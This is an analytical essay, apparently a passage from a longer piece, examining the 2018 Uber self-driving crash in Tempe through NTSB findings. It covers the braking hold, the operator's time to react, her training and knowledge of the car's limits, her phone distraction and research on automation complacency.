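The car's design included an alert to the operator. The NTSB's preliminary report stated that it did not, and the final report corrected this. The preliminary statement does fit the moment that report was discussing, when the software first determined that the car needed emergency braking. The hold itself was not a warning, because although the final report describes the hold and the alert as parts of one procedure, it also states that the operator got no alert when the hold began.

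The one-second gap between the two events matters for judging the operator. If an alert had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, she would have been slow to respond to it, but none sounded until the collision was practically certain.

### Alerts when the system handed back control

ATG had given more thought to alerts for a different situation, in which the ADS stopped driving and returned control to the operator. The NTSB describes two kinds of handover:

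- If the ADS could anticipate the handover, for example because the car was about to leave the mapped area, it sounded an alert before it began to disengage. If the operator didn't take over, it sounded another alert as it disengaged and began to slow the car gradually.
- If the handover was sudden, for example because of a sensor error or a problem with recording data, the alert sounded at the moment of disengagement.

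A data-recording problem therefore triggered an immediate alert, while an object that the software placed fully in the car's path triggered one only after a second's delay, if at all. The difference makes some sense, because after a disengagement nobody is driving unless the operator takes over, so she has to know at once. During the hold, the ADS was still driving, and frequent false alerts might have taught operators to ignore the sound. But ATG worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake hard, and sounding an alert wouldn't have caused that.

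Earlier on the trip, the operator took three seconds to respond to a handover alert. She tagged the event on the tablet and switched the ADS back on ten seconds after taking over. The NTSB does not state which kind of handover it was.

This episode shows that she could hear an alert, understand it and act on it. It is weaker evidence of how fast she could act, because nothing suggests she faced a hazard, so she may have had no reason to hurry. But a car at 45 mph covers almost 200 feet in three seconds, and a three-second response would have come too late after any alert the software could have given once it recognised the emergency in Tempe.

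### What was on the tablet?

ATG had mounted the tablet over Volvo's infotainment screen. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it. After the operator took over from the ADS, two icons appeared for ten seconds so that she could record why. She was to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if it had not, which usually meant the ADS had behaved oddly.

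ATG gave investigators the tablet's data, including a video of everything it displayed and every touch. After the operator switched the ADS back on, she did not use the tablet again, and it displayed nothing that required her input. The NTSB also found that the tablet presented no alerts immediately before the crash.

It is less clear whether the tablet showed the objects that the software had detected. The NTSB's descriptions mention only the route and the vehicle's movement, not pedestrians, other vehicles, changes in how the software classified an object, predicted paths or withheld braking. The investigators were studying what the operator had been doing with the tablet, so they would probably have mentioned any of these if the screen had shown them. They could still have left them out, because a screen can show detected objects without requiring any input. Most likely the operator had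 a moving map and nothing that showed whether the software had detected Herzberg or how it had classified her.

The preliminary report includes an image of the software's view of the road 1.3 seconds before impact, with coloured bands marking the distance ahead and a shaded strip for the car's path. The image comes from a playback of the recorded data that investigators used after the crash, so it is not evidence of what was on the operator's screen.

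A display of detected objects might have helped an operator who was supervising the car closely. She could have compared the changing labels with the woman she saw crossing the road and concluded that the software was wrong. But if the display was on a centre-console tablet, she would have had to look away from the pedestrian to read it.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested a version of this idea that avoids the problem by projecting the information onto the driver's view of the road. Each of 48 drivers in a simulator faced six "silent failures", in which the automated system mishandled a hazard without asking the driver to take over. In one, a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked vehicle. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the system had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. When the system failed,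 the hazard had no box around it, or the planned path ran straight through it.

The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, and the planned path increased their trust in the system most. The analysis suggested that the displays improved takeovers by increasing that awareness. The paper cites the Tempe crash as an example of how a perception failure can escalate when the driver is unaware of the hazard. The result supports showing operators what the software has detected, but it comes from a simulator study of drivers aged 23 to 42. A projection on the windscreen can also only help someone who is facing it.

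### How long an attentive operator had

Because the car gave no useful alert, the operator's time to react depended on when a person watching the road could have seen Herzberg. Four days after the crash, Tempe police tested this at the site at 10 pm, in the same lighting. One officer, in similar dark clothes and holding a bicycle, stood at points along Herzberg's likely path while another drove the crash car towards the area at 5 mph. The driver could see the officer at the median edge of the road from 637 feet away.

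That distance is probably generous, since the driver was moving slowly and presumably knew that someone would be there. But the car was only about 350 feet from Herzberg when its sensors first detected her. The NTSB also found that nothing would have blocked the view of her from the driver's seat between that moment and the impact.

NTSB investigators found visibility at the site considerably better than in the dashboard video, in which Herzberg appears late. The NTSB warned that the recording is unlikely to show exactly what the operator could have seen, because of the darkness and the quality of the camera. Five of the six nearby street lights were working when police arrived. The two nearest to the point of impact were about 50 feet before it, one on each side of the road.

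The NTSB allowed that an attentive driver might have spotted Herzberg later than the sensors did. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was at the end of a long left-hand curve and still under a highway overpass. Drivers in a curve don't usually scan beyond their own lane, but this curve is very gentle, with a radius of 3,280 feet, so the NTSB's allowance may favor the operator. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it would hit Herzberg, who had just entered the next lane. From there, a driver scanning the road normally would have had her in view.

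The NTSB then calculated how long such a driver could have waited before braking at full force and still have stopped in time. It arrived at 1.9 seconds from the start of the straight, or 3.5 seconds from the sensors' first detection, and summarised the range as 2 to 4 seconds.

These figures seem to come from subtracting the stopping time from the time to impact. The NTSB says the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g, and 5.6 minus 2.1 is exactly 3.5. For the start of the straight, 3.9 minus 2.1 gives 1.8, so the published 1.9 may reflect rounding.

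Subtracting the times understates the margin. The time to impact describes a car that keeps going at close to its original speed, but a car that is braking steadily to a stop averages half its original speed, so it covers only half as much ground in the same time. The better comparison is between distances, and the following is a rough calculation of that kind, not the NTSB's:

1. At the start of the straight, the car was travelling at 44.8 mph, or 65.7 feet per second.
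2. Braking at 0.92 g, it would have stopped in about 73 feet.
3. That leaves 170 feet of the original 243 for the driver to notice Herzberg and react.
4. At 65.7 feet per second, the car takes about 2.6 seconds to cover 170 feet.

The same method gives the following margins from other starting points. The last two distances are estimates from the logged speeds.

| Starting point | Distance from impact | NTSB's margin | Margin by distance |
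|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors first detect Herzberg (5.6 seconds before) | 350 feet | 3.5 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Car reaches the straight (3.9 seconds before) | 243 feet | 1.9 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Herzberg appears on video (about 2 seconds before) | 125 feet | Not given | 0.8 seconds |
| Operator looks up (about 1 second before) | 60 feet | Not given | None |

The crash can look unavoidable to someone who has seen only the video, because a driver who first saw Herzberg when she appeared on camera would have had less than a second to react (third row).

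By the time the operator looked up, the car was too close to Herzberg to stop before reaching her. Even with full braking at that instant, it would still have been moving at about 13 mph when it reached Herzberg. If the operator had taken half a second to react, it would have been moving at about 32 mph.

These margins assume that the brakes reach full force immediately and that the driver uses all of it, which many drivers don't. At a more ordinary 0.5 g, the 2.6-second margin falls to about 1.7 seconds. But the car did not have to stop completely to miss Herzberg. She was walking out of its path, so arriving a little later might have been enough.

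### How fast do people take over?

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment when an automated system asks the driver to take control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject and counted a takeover as starting with the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They give two sets of figures:

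- In 1,143 takeovers reported for four vehicle manufacturers, the mean ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds.
- In 520 cases from the research literature, mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The first average is well below both figures for the attentive driver's margin. The second slightly exceeds even the longer figure, 2.6 seconds, but it includes drivers who were reading, watching something or doing another task when the request came, and drivers in situations that weren't urgent. The NTSB's attentive operator would already have been watching the road with her hands near the wheel. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people took over faster in urgent situations and substantially more slowly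 when using a handheld device.

Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning a minority of drivers take much longer than the mean. Some attentive operators would not have responded within a margin of two to three seconds, so the NTSB was right to say only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time.

The alert in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a third of the shortest mean time in the review. Even if it had sounded at the start of the hold, an operator who took the average 1.14 seconds would have touched the controls just as the car reached Herzberg. In Volvo's simulations, its collision warning, which ATG had switched off, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact.

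Late warnings aren't unique to Uber. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* puts the usual lead time of a takeover request at 3 to 7 seconds, but two cars in its road tests gave their drivers only 0.47 and 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane. The paper describes this as a significant risk. Leaving a lane doesn't always lead to a collision, so the comparison with Tempe is only approximate.

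A more basic problem is that most of this research measures response time from a request to take over, and an operator in Uber's car was supposed to act without one. Recordings of ordinary driving come closer to that job. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers from driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged, so people who are watching the road can and do step in unprompted.

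Drivers don't always resolve the danger at once, however. Wang and Zhou looked separately at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement. The NTSB's margin doesn't allow for such a delay because it assumes maximum braking from the start. But many of the recorded drivers probably didn't need to brake hard, so the 1.2 seconds shouldn't simply be subtracted from the margin.

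The recordings also can't show how long the drivers had been watching the hazard before they acted, which could matter a good deal in a car that normally brakes for itself. Wang, He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. An attentive operator in Tempe might have seen Herzberg as the car came out of the curve and waited for it to slow down. ATG's rule to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent gave her a reason to wait.

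At 44.8 mph, Uber's software needed about 138 feet to stop, including the distance travelled while the braking built up under its jerk limit. A person braking at full force needed about 73 feet. By this estimate, an operator who trusted the car until it could no longer stop itself would have had 65 feet, or about one second, to realise this and brake. That second would have started about 2.2 seconds before the impact, and the car would not have marked it with a sound or message. An operator who knew that the software would not brake hard in an emergency would have had good reason to act sooner.

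## What did the operator know about the car's limits?

The NTSB found that the operator's "knowledge of the automated driving system operation" was not a factor in the crash. In its final report, it reasoned that she had a valid licence and considerable driving experience, had received training, and knew how the system worked. It also ruled out fatigue, drugs and the car's mechanical condition.

The NTSB found that the operator was knowledgeable about Uber's automated driving system and that her knowledge was not a factor in the crash. This contradicts the common account that she did not know the car's limits, but it doesn't show that she knew all of them. The NTSB did not go through the limits one by one, and any gap in her knowledge may have made no difference because she wasn't looking at the road. The finding also doesn't cover Volvo's braking system.

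"Knowing the car's limits" could mean knowing any of the following, and the evidence is different for each:

- that the car could fail, so that she would have to step in;
- that the software did not assign people away from crosswalks the goal of crossing;
- that Volvo's emergency braking was off, and that Uber's software would wait a second in an emergency and would not brake hard just to soften a crash;
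- what the car had detected at that moment.

### Her training and experience

ATG hired the operator on 23 June 2017. She had previously moderated online content and driven part-time for Uber's ride service. The NTSB's operations report dates the stages of her training, and the final report describes what ATG taught in each:

1. **Onboarding, 5 to 7 July, in Tempe.** Trainees usually spent this first week in Pittsburgh, with three days in a classroom on ATG's policies and procedures and two days getting used to the car. Scheduling problems kept her in Tempe.
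2. **Closed course, 10 to 14 July, in Pittsburgh.** Trainees practised handling the car and making decisions in critical situations. They also learned how to operate the ADS, what its limitations were and what operators had to do while it drove. They had to pass a written test and a driving test to continue.
3. **Final stage, 17 to 28 July, in Tempe.** A mentor rode with each trainee on public roads, coached them on the ADS, and decided whether they were ready or needed more training.

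On the closed course, ATG used motorised dummies as pedestrians to teach trainees to scan for people on crosswalks and for jaywalkers. ATG also trained operators to deal with cyclists, animals and drivers who broke the rules, and told them to "stay vigilant to recognize these behaviors before they happen".

The operator passed all the required training and later attended recurrent classes. She began as an event tagger, the second employee who recorded what the car did, and on 25 October 2017 ATG assigned her to work alone. By the time of the crash, she had driven the test cars for 234 hours, and the ADS had been in control for 152 of them. She had completed the Tempe loop 73 times. That route made up 18 percent of her driving time, or about 42 hours.

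This is good evidence that ATG taught her something about the system's limitations, but weaker evidence of which ones. The NTSB does not list the limitations or describe the questions in the written test. None of the operations report's nine attachments is a syllabus or test paper. She received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, but ATG awarded it for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so it is weak evidence of what she understood.

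The most obvious place to look for an answer is the transcript of the operator's interview with investigators, which the NTSB filed with a separate report on human performance. In its account of the operator, the NTSB uses the interview to describe her health, her movements that day, her phones, the tablet and her encounters with jaywalkers, but it reports nothing she said about braking. The investigators may not have asked, or they may have thought her answer unimportant. Her word alone might not have settled the question anyway, since her account of using the tablet before the crash did not match the tablet's data.

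### Did she know that the car could fail?

The operator knew the car had limits because her job was to compensate for them. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group trained operators to take over at a moment's notice by steering around a hazard or braking immediately. It also expected them to report errors and near misses, and one tag on the tablet was for cases where the automated driving system (ADS) reacted wrongly to something it should have been able to handle. On the crash trip, the ADS had handed control back to her once.

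She and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the ADS was driving. So she knew both that the software made mistakes and that pedestrians might step out in places like North Mill Avenue.

It is harder to know how likely she thought a failure was at any given moment. Someone can believe that a car will fail sooner or later and also believe, usually correctly, that it won't fail in the next five seconds, so they may know the car's limits and still behave as though it had none.

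### Did she know about the missing goal of crossing?

The NTSB's published reports do not show whether the operator knew that the software did not assign pedestrians outside crosswalks the goal of crossing the street. The training exercises with dummies taught her to look for jaywalkers, but not how the software handled them. A trainee might have concluded that the car handled jaywalkers badly or taken the exercises as ordinary defensive driving.

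The operator's experience on the road could have misled her about the car's limits. The software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, so the car may have responded properly to many of the jaywalkers she met. The NTSB does not describe how the car behaved in those encounters, and its final report is inconsistent about how often operators met jaywalkers, giving "routinely" in the factual part and "occasionally" in the analysis. An operator who had watched the car slow down for a dozen jaywalkers could reasonably have believed that it would slow down for the next one.

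It isn't clear that this limit mattered much in the crash. Brad Templeton, who writes a blog on self-driving cars, argued in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* that the software's flaws with pedestrians outside crosswalks played no role. The NTSB disagreed, and named the software's lack of a goal for these pedestrians as one of three reasons it could not predict Herzberg's path. Templeton has a point about the sequence of events, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and so never reached the stage of choosing a pedestrian's goal for her.

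In practice, knowing about this limit would have given the operator a stronger reason to watch for jaywalkers, which ATG had already told her to do.

### Did she know that the car would not brake hard?

The common account depends mainly on this limit, but the NTSB does not say whether she knew about it. It says ATG taught trainees about "the system's limitations", but not whether these included the Volvo shutdown, the one-second hold or the rule against braking hard just to soften a crash.

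There are some reasons to think she did know. ATG treated the operator as its main safeguard in an emergency, so it had an obvious reason to tell her when the software would leave the braking to her. It also had regular chances to tell her. During each shift, operators attended a briefing on the latest testing or software upgrades, and at the end they had a debrief with a supervisor. They also had to evaluate new versions of the software. A change to emergency braking would have been a natural subject for the briefings.

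The timing is one reason for doubt. A late-2017 email from ATG engineers reportedly announced that they were turning off emergency manoeuvres, but the operator had finished her initial training in July. If the email marks the start of the one-second hold, her written test and her week on the closed course could not have covered it, and she could have learned about it only from a later class, a briefing or a colleague.

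She also had almost no chance of discovering the hold for herself:

- If the hazard was false, the car simply kept driving.
- If the hazard was real and she braked, the episode looked like any other takeover.
- The alert at the end of the hold was so rare that an operator could work for years without hearing it.

Volvo's automatic braking could also have misled her. It was on whenever a person drove the car, and she had driven ATG's test cars by hand for about 82 hours. If she got a collision warning in that time, she would have learned that the car had such a system, but not that it switched off when the ADS took over. Some of those hours may have been in Ford Fusions, ATG's earlier test cars, but the NTSB does not divide her hours by model.

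It is quite possible that the operator didn't know the braking rules, and there is a plausible explanation of how that could have happened, but neither is evidence that she didn't. ATG could have explained all the rules in a couple of minutes at the start of a shift, and the NTSB's reports would look much the same.

### Did she know what the car had detected?

The operator almost certainly did not know how the software had classified Herzberg or what path it had predicted for her. The tablet probably did not show this, and the car's only alert came too late to help.

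Even if ATG had taught the operator every rule in the software, she would not have known that it was treating a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle in the next lane. She could have found out only if the car had alerted her, or by watching the road and noticing that the car was not reacting.

The car had started to slow for its right turn, and an operator watching the road could also have mistaken this for a response to Herzberg. This probably would not have misled anyone for long enough to matter, because the car had lost only about 1 mph by 1.5 seconds before the impact, when it was already too late to stop.

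An attentive operator who saw a person walking towards the car's lane would have had enough reason to act without knowing what the software had detected. Knowing more about the software's predictions would mainly have helped an operator who saw Herzberg and was deciding whether to intervene or rely on the car.

### When was she supposed to step in?

The most awkward part of ATG's design was that it expected the operator to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was truly imminent, and not because of a system error or a misclassified object. The word "only" comes from a footnote in the NTSB's final report, and the wording in its *Vehicle Automation Report* is slightly looser.

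This makes little sense as an instruction to a driver. The operator could not see how the software had classified an object, so she could not tell whether the classification was correct. She also got no signal when the software registered an emergency, and the car kept driving whether the emergency was real or false. She could tell the difference only by looking at the road to see if something was in the way, which she would have had to do even without the instruction.

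The expectation makes more sense as part of the software's design. ATG's engineers justified holding back the brakes for a second by assuming that a person would respond to real hazards and ignore false ones. This gave the operator a role in the software's emergency procedure, but it does not mean that anyone explained the role to her. The NTSB's reports do not show that ATG taught operators the "truly imminent" standard.

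According to the NTSB's operations report, the person in the driver's seat had to be ready to take control "for any reason", including when the car ran a red light, drifted into another lane, left its route or made any unsafe manoeuvre. The preliminary report described a similar role. Phoenix New Times, a local newspaper, reported that Uber had told investigators it counted on the person in the seat to step in whenever the software did not "perform appropriately".

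The tablet also suggests that ATG expected operators to take over in ordinary situations. It had an "Autonomy" button for takeovers in non-hazardous situations, which would have been useless if operators were supposed to take over only when a collision was about to happen.

The broad duty probably applied to driving in general, and the narrow expectation only to moments when the software had registered an emergency. If so, the two are compatible, but an operator could not have applied the narrow one because she didn't know when the software had registered an emergency.

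The difference between the broad and narrow duties could still have mattered to an attentive operator. Under the broad duty, she should have braked as soon as the car failed to slow for a person walking across the road. Under the narrow one, she might have waited to see whether the car would avoid the person. She would then have had only about a second to brake once the software could no longer stop the car, slightly less than the average takeover time in the manufacturers' data. Many people who waited until it was clear that the car would not stop would therefore have braked too late to stop in time.

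If ATG taught its operators to wait, that training was dangerous, but if it taught them only the broad duty, the "truly imminent" expectation probably didn't affect what the operator did.

### How the training changed after the crash

By the time ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it had renamed its operators "mission specialists" and rewritten their training. The table compares the old and new training programmes as the NTSB describes them.

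| | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least three weeks | At least three weeks, with 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before operating a test car |
| Tests | Written test and driving test | Written test and driving test |
| Limits of Uber's ADS | Covered in the second week | Covered, with further instruction |
| Volvo's driver assistance | Not mentioned | Functions and limitations covered |
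| Distraction | Policy on phones, taught with other policies | Separate instruction on distracted driving and the phone policy |
| Later training | Recurrent classes | Remedial training and annual recertification |

The addition of Volvo's systems somewhat supports the view that operators had not known enough about the car. ATG's internal review, which the NTSB summarises in its operations report, also recommended more training to improve operators' "overall knowledge of the vehicle and self-driving system". ATG probably would not have recommended this if it thought its operators already understood the car well.

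But ATG may have added the new material on Volvo's systems for a more ordinary reason. Before the crash, those systems were off whenever the ADS was driving, and afterwards ATG kept them on. Operators now had to know what the systems would do, because Volvo's system could issue a warning or brake suddenly while Uber's software was driving. ATG might have added this instruction even if every operator had known in March 2018 that Volvo's braking was off.

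ATG's treatment of its existing operators also suggests that it didn't see their knowledge of the software's limits as the main problem. Those who returned had to complete at least 30 hours of extra training, which focused on driving skills and communication between the two people in the car, not on what the software couldn't do. The internal review was likely to lead to dozens of changes, and a company whose car has just killed someone tends to recommend improvements in every area.

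In Pennsylvania, where ATG resumed testing, the transportation department's July 2018 guidance called for testers to submit a safety plan describing how they informed their drivers of the system's operational limitations. Arizona had not asked ATG for anything similar.

### Would knowing the braking rules have changed what she did?

If the operator did not know that the car would hold back its brakes, that could have contributed to the crash by slowing her reaction once she saw Herzberg or by making her less careful during the whole trip.

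The timing of her reaction gives little support to the idea that she expected the car to brake. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The software's one-second hold on braking had already started by then, so she was facing the road for most of it. If she had been expecting the car to brake, this is when she would have waited for it.

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, about one second after she looked up, though the time she looked up is approximate. That is close to an ordinary takeover time, so there is no sign of an extra delay. The sequence is too short to show whether she steered before braking because she assumed the car would brake, and she did brake 0.7 seconds after the impact.

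The second, more serious possibility is that her ignorance of the braking rules helps explain why she wasn't watching, rather than having delayed her reaction to Herzberg. If she believed the car would brake hard as a last resort, looking away for a few seconds could have seemed fairly safe. An operator who knew that it wouldn't might have put her phone away.

I think this is the best version of the ignorance thesis, and the NTSB did not examine it. But the operator already had good reasons to watch the road. She knew that the software made mistakes and that people crossed mid-block. ATG had trained her to keep a foot above the brake and prohibited phone use while driving. If all this did not keep her eyes on the road, one more fact about the software might not have either.

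A specific, alarming warning such as "if you miss a pedestrian, the car will not brake hard to save them" would plausibly work better than a vague one such as "the car can make mistakes." ATG had cameras facing its operators, so it could have tested this by comparing how often they looked away before and after such a briefing. The NTSB reports no such comparison, so the warning's effect is unknown.

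Green's *Death By Uber 4*, a human-factors critique of the NTSB's report, gives a reason to expect that knowing the car's limits would have had only a small effect. Green argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the route 72 times without trouble (the NTSB's count is 73). He objects to the NTSB naming the operator as the probable cause, and to the concept of automation complacency, which he thinks places the fault in the person's head. His objection also applies to explaining the crash by the operator's ignorance, since a missing belief is in the person's head too. If long, uneventful monitoring reduces anyone's attention, it will reduce the attention of someone who knows the braking rules.

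"Inevitable" is probably too strong. Some operators may have kept watching on their seventieth lap, and the NTSB does not report how attentive the others were on this loop. But even if only a weaker version of Green's claim is true, knowing the car's limits would seem to be a poor safeguard on its own.

### Was this mode confusion?

The car's design made mode confusion possible both in the switch from Volvo's emergency braking to Uber's and in the hold, which began without any signal to the operator. The pilots in the research on cockpit automation had a display that named the current mode, though they often missed the changes. The operator in Tempe had no comparable display for the hold.

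An attentive operator who saw Herzberg and waited for the car to slow down could easily have been caught off guard by its braking rules. Mode confusion would then have been a good description of the crash, and teaching her those rules would have been a sensible remedy.

The operator in Tempe was looking down for most of the time when misinterpreting the car's behavior could have mattered. She could not have misinterpreted its response to a pedestrian she had not seen. The NTSB's explanation, visual distraction, accounts for her delay in reacting without assuming that she held any false belief about the car.

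Still, she could have had mode confusion even though she wasn't looking at the road. If she thought throughout the trip that the car would brake hard in an emergency, she was confused about its mode. Showing that this contributed to the crash would require evidence that she held this belief and that it made her more willing to look away. The NTSB's published findings do not establish either.

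## Why was the operator not watching the road?

Strong evidence shows that the operator was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and that a television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip. It is less clear why she did this when her job was to watch the road, and whether ATG should have expected it.

### What the cameras and phone records show

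ATG had fitted the car with a fleet-monitoring system that included a camera facing the driver's seat. Its video shows the operator taking a cell phone out of a backpack about 15 minutes before the drive started, while the car was still in ATG's garage. She put the phone at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. Before she reached the public road, she looked towards something there several times and appeared to handle it.

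The NTSB measured where the operator looked during the 39 minutes the car was on public roads. The car was stopped in traffic for 7.5 of those minutes. In the other 31.5, she spent 34 percent of the time, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to cover a third of a mile. It came about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on her first lap, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue where the crash happened.

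In about the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. Seven of these looks lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. The final look was longer than most, beginning about 6 seconds before the impact and ending about 1 second before it. It began almost exactly when the sensors first detected Herzberg, and it covered all of the two to four seconds in which an attentive driver could have started to brake and still stopped.

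In their own count from the video, Tempe police found that the operator looked down 204 times, always towards the same spot near her right knee, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. Her eyes were off the road for more than six minutes and for 3.67 of the 11.8 miles travelled.

The police counted six minutes in which the operator looked away from the road, well short of the NTSB's 11. They worked from nine segments of video, which may not have covered the whole trip. The proportions are closer, since the police found that she was looking away for 31 percent of the distance and the NTSB found that she was looking away for 34 percent of the driving time.

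Sperling (2018), in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu*, reported that the police also put the moment the operator looked up at 0.5 seconds before the impact. The NTSB put it at 1 second. Either was too late to stop. If the police figure is right, she had her hands on the wheel within half a second of looking up, which makes it even less likely that she saw Herzberg and waited for the car to brake.

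The phone evidence comes from records that police obtained from streaming companies. The NTSB found that the operator's account had been streaming a television show continuously from 9:16 pm to 9:59 pm, which covers the whole trip and the minute after the crash. The Los Angeles Times, in *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018), identified the service as Hulu and the show as *The Voice*, a singing competition.

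These records prove only that the show was playing. The evidence that she was watching it is that she had put the phone in the console and repeatedly looked at the same place while the show streamed. No camera recorded the phone's screen, so she could have been only listening, as other drivers listen to the radio. But then she spent a third of her driving time looking at something else near the bottom of the console, and the published evidence doesn't suggest what that could have been.

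### Her own account

The table sets the operator's statements to investigators against the other evidence.

| What she said | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| She had put her personal phone in her purse before driving | Video shows her putting a phone in the centre console before the drive |
| Her company phone was on the passenger seat | Nothing published contradicts this |
| Neither phone was in use until she called 911 | Her account was streaming a show from 9:16 pm to 9:59 pm |
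| She was interacting with the tablet moments before the crash | She had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes |

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she also gave a weaker version of the last statement, saying only that she had been monitoring the system's interface. The tablet's data can't disprove that, since a person can look at a moving map without touching it. But the direction of her gaze counts against it, because the NTSB described her as looking at the bottom of the console, and the tablet sat above the place where she had put the phone.

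NTSB investigators found a slot just below the tablet that could hold a phone in good view of the driver's seat, but the video does not show whether the operator used it. Some of her looks away from the road may have been at the tablet, but most probably were not, because the tablet needed nothing from her in the last 19 minutes before the crash.

The operator said the company phone was on the passenger seat, but her eyes kept going to the console. This suggests she was not reading work messages on that phone, which would have been a very different kind of distraction from watching a show.

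### Why people stop watching machines that work

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Researchers have defined complacency differently. A NASA report by Prinzel (2002) described it as a kind of self-satisfaction, in which someone stops being vigilant because they assume without good reason that the system is fine. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) described it as too little attention to an automated system and its output, typically because the system seldom fails. Green's objection that the concept places the fault in the operator's mind applies less to this later definition, because it describes where attention goes rather than the operator's attitude.

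The NTSB drew on evidence of complacency from several fields. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found it in people monitoring a simulated industrial operation with several systems, and Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) found it in air traffic control. The NTSB had also found it when investigating the 1995 grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, a passenger ship, near Nantucket. Researchers in this area have repeatedly found that complacency is lower when the task is simple and that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

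An example with invented numbers shows how the second pattern can arise. Suppose two operators each look away from the road a third of the time. One supervises a car that needs her to step in without warning once every 10 hours, and the other a car that needs this once every 1,000 hours. The Tempe operator had supervised the ADS for 152 hours. In that time, the first operator would miss about five of these moments and would learn quickly that looking away is dangerous. The second would have only about a 5 percent chance of missing even one, so her experience would teach her that looking away is safe.

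The more reliable car is still safer. Even if its operator never looked up, she would miss one failure every 1,000 hours, compared with one every 30 hours in the other car. The danger is in overestimating how many failures the operator will catch. If a developer assumes that an operator will miss one failure in ten, but she looks away a third of the time, she will miss more than three times as many failures as the developer planned for.

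It is less clear how often the ADS failed in this operator's experience. Bruce Landsberg, then the board's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the NTSB report that she had made the same trip 73 times "successfully", and gave this as the explanation for her behaviour. But she may have taken over many times on those trips, and the NTSB does not say how often she did. Accounts from ATG's employees suggest that the software was not very reliable.

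The kind of failure may matter more than the number. Failures to react to a pedestrian were presumably much rarer than handovers, when the system returned control to the operator, and they gave no useful alert. An operator who heard a sound at every handover could easily have come to rely on it. She had little reason to think otherwise on that road, since the ten-year crash history of that part of North Mill Avenue listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries.

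Ordinary drivers who supervise driver-assistance systems have similar lapses. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) said that drivers are poor at monitoring automation and often disengage from driving, sometimes for long periods. By then the agency had investigated four crashes of Teslas with Autopilot engaged, three of them fatal.

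Crash investigations can't show how common such lapses are, because they leave out every trip on which a distracted driver got home safely. The recordings that Wang and Zhou studied are more encouraging, since drivers often stepped in before the system disengaged, but they omit the occasions when a driver should have stepped in and did not. The NTSB's summary that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures is fair as a warning to designers, but it doesn't mean that every operator will spend a third of a trip looking at a phone.

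### From two operators to one

When the operator joined ATG in June 2017, each test car carried two people. The person in the driver's seat watched the road and was ready to take over. The person in the passenger seat, whom ATG called the co-pilot or event tagger, used a laptop to follow the car's path and record anything unusual. The co-pilot also called out road signs, helped with navigation and kept in touch with the base.

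ATG combined the two jobs in September and October 2017. It told the NTSB that this let it put more test vehicles on the road, and that the new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs. The operator had worked alone for less than five months when the crash happened.

The NTSB accepted that the tablet made tagging easier but found that the sole operator still had more to do than before, since she now had to look away from the road to use it. This extra work had little to do with the crash, because she was not tagging anything at the time.

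Losing the second operator probably mattered much more. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg. The NTSB also thought that a second operator reminded the driver of their responsibilities. Few people would stream a television show for 39 minutes beside a colleague whose job was to note what went wrong.

ATG had already switched off Volvo's emergency braking and limited its own, so safety depended more on the operator. The NTSB considered the removal of the second operator "even more significant" for that reason. A second operator was still an imperfect safeguard, because they had a laptop to look at and two people can grow complacent together.

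Landsberg thought ATG itself had become complacent. He said the company dropped the observer because the tests were going so well and tagging had become easier. ATG told the NTSB it did so to run more cars, which is compatible with Landsberg's account.

### Who was checking?

ATG had rules against what the operator did. Its policy barred drivers from using a hand-held mobile device in a test vehicle, and posters next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe read "It can wait." ATG classed any physical use of a phone while operating a test vehicle as a critical infraction, the most serious of three levels, and the penalty was dismissal.

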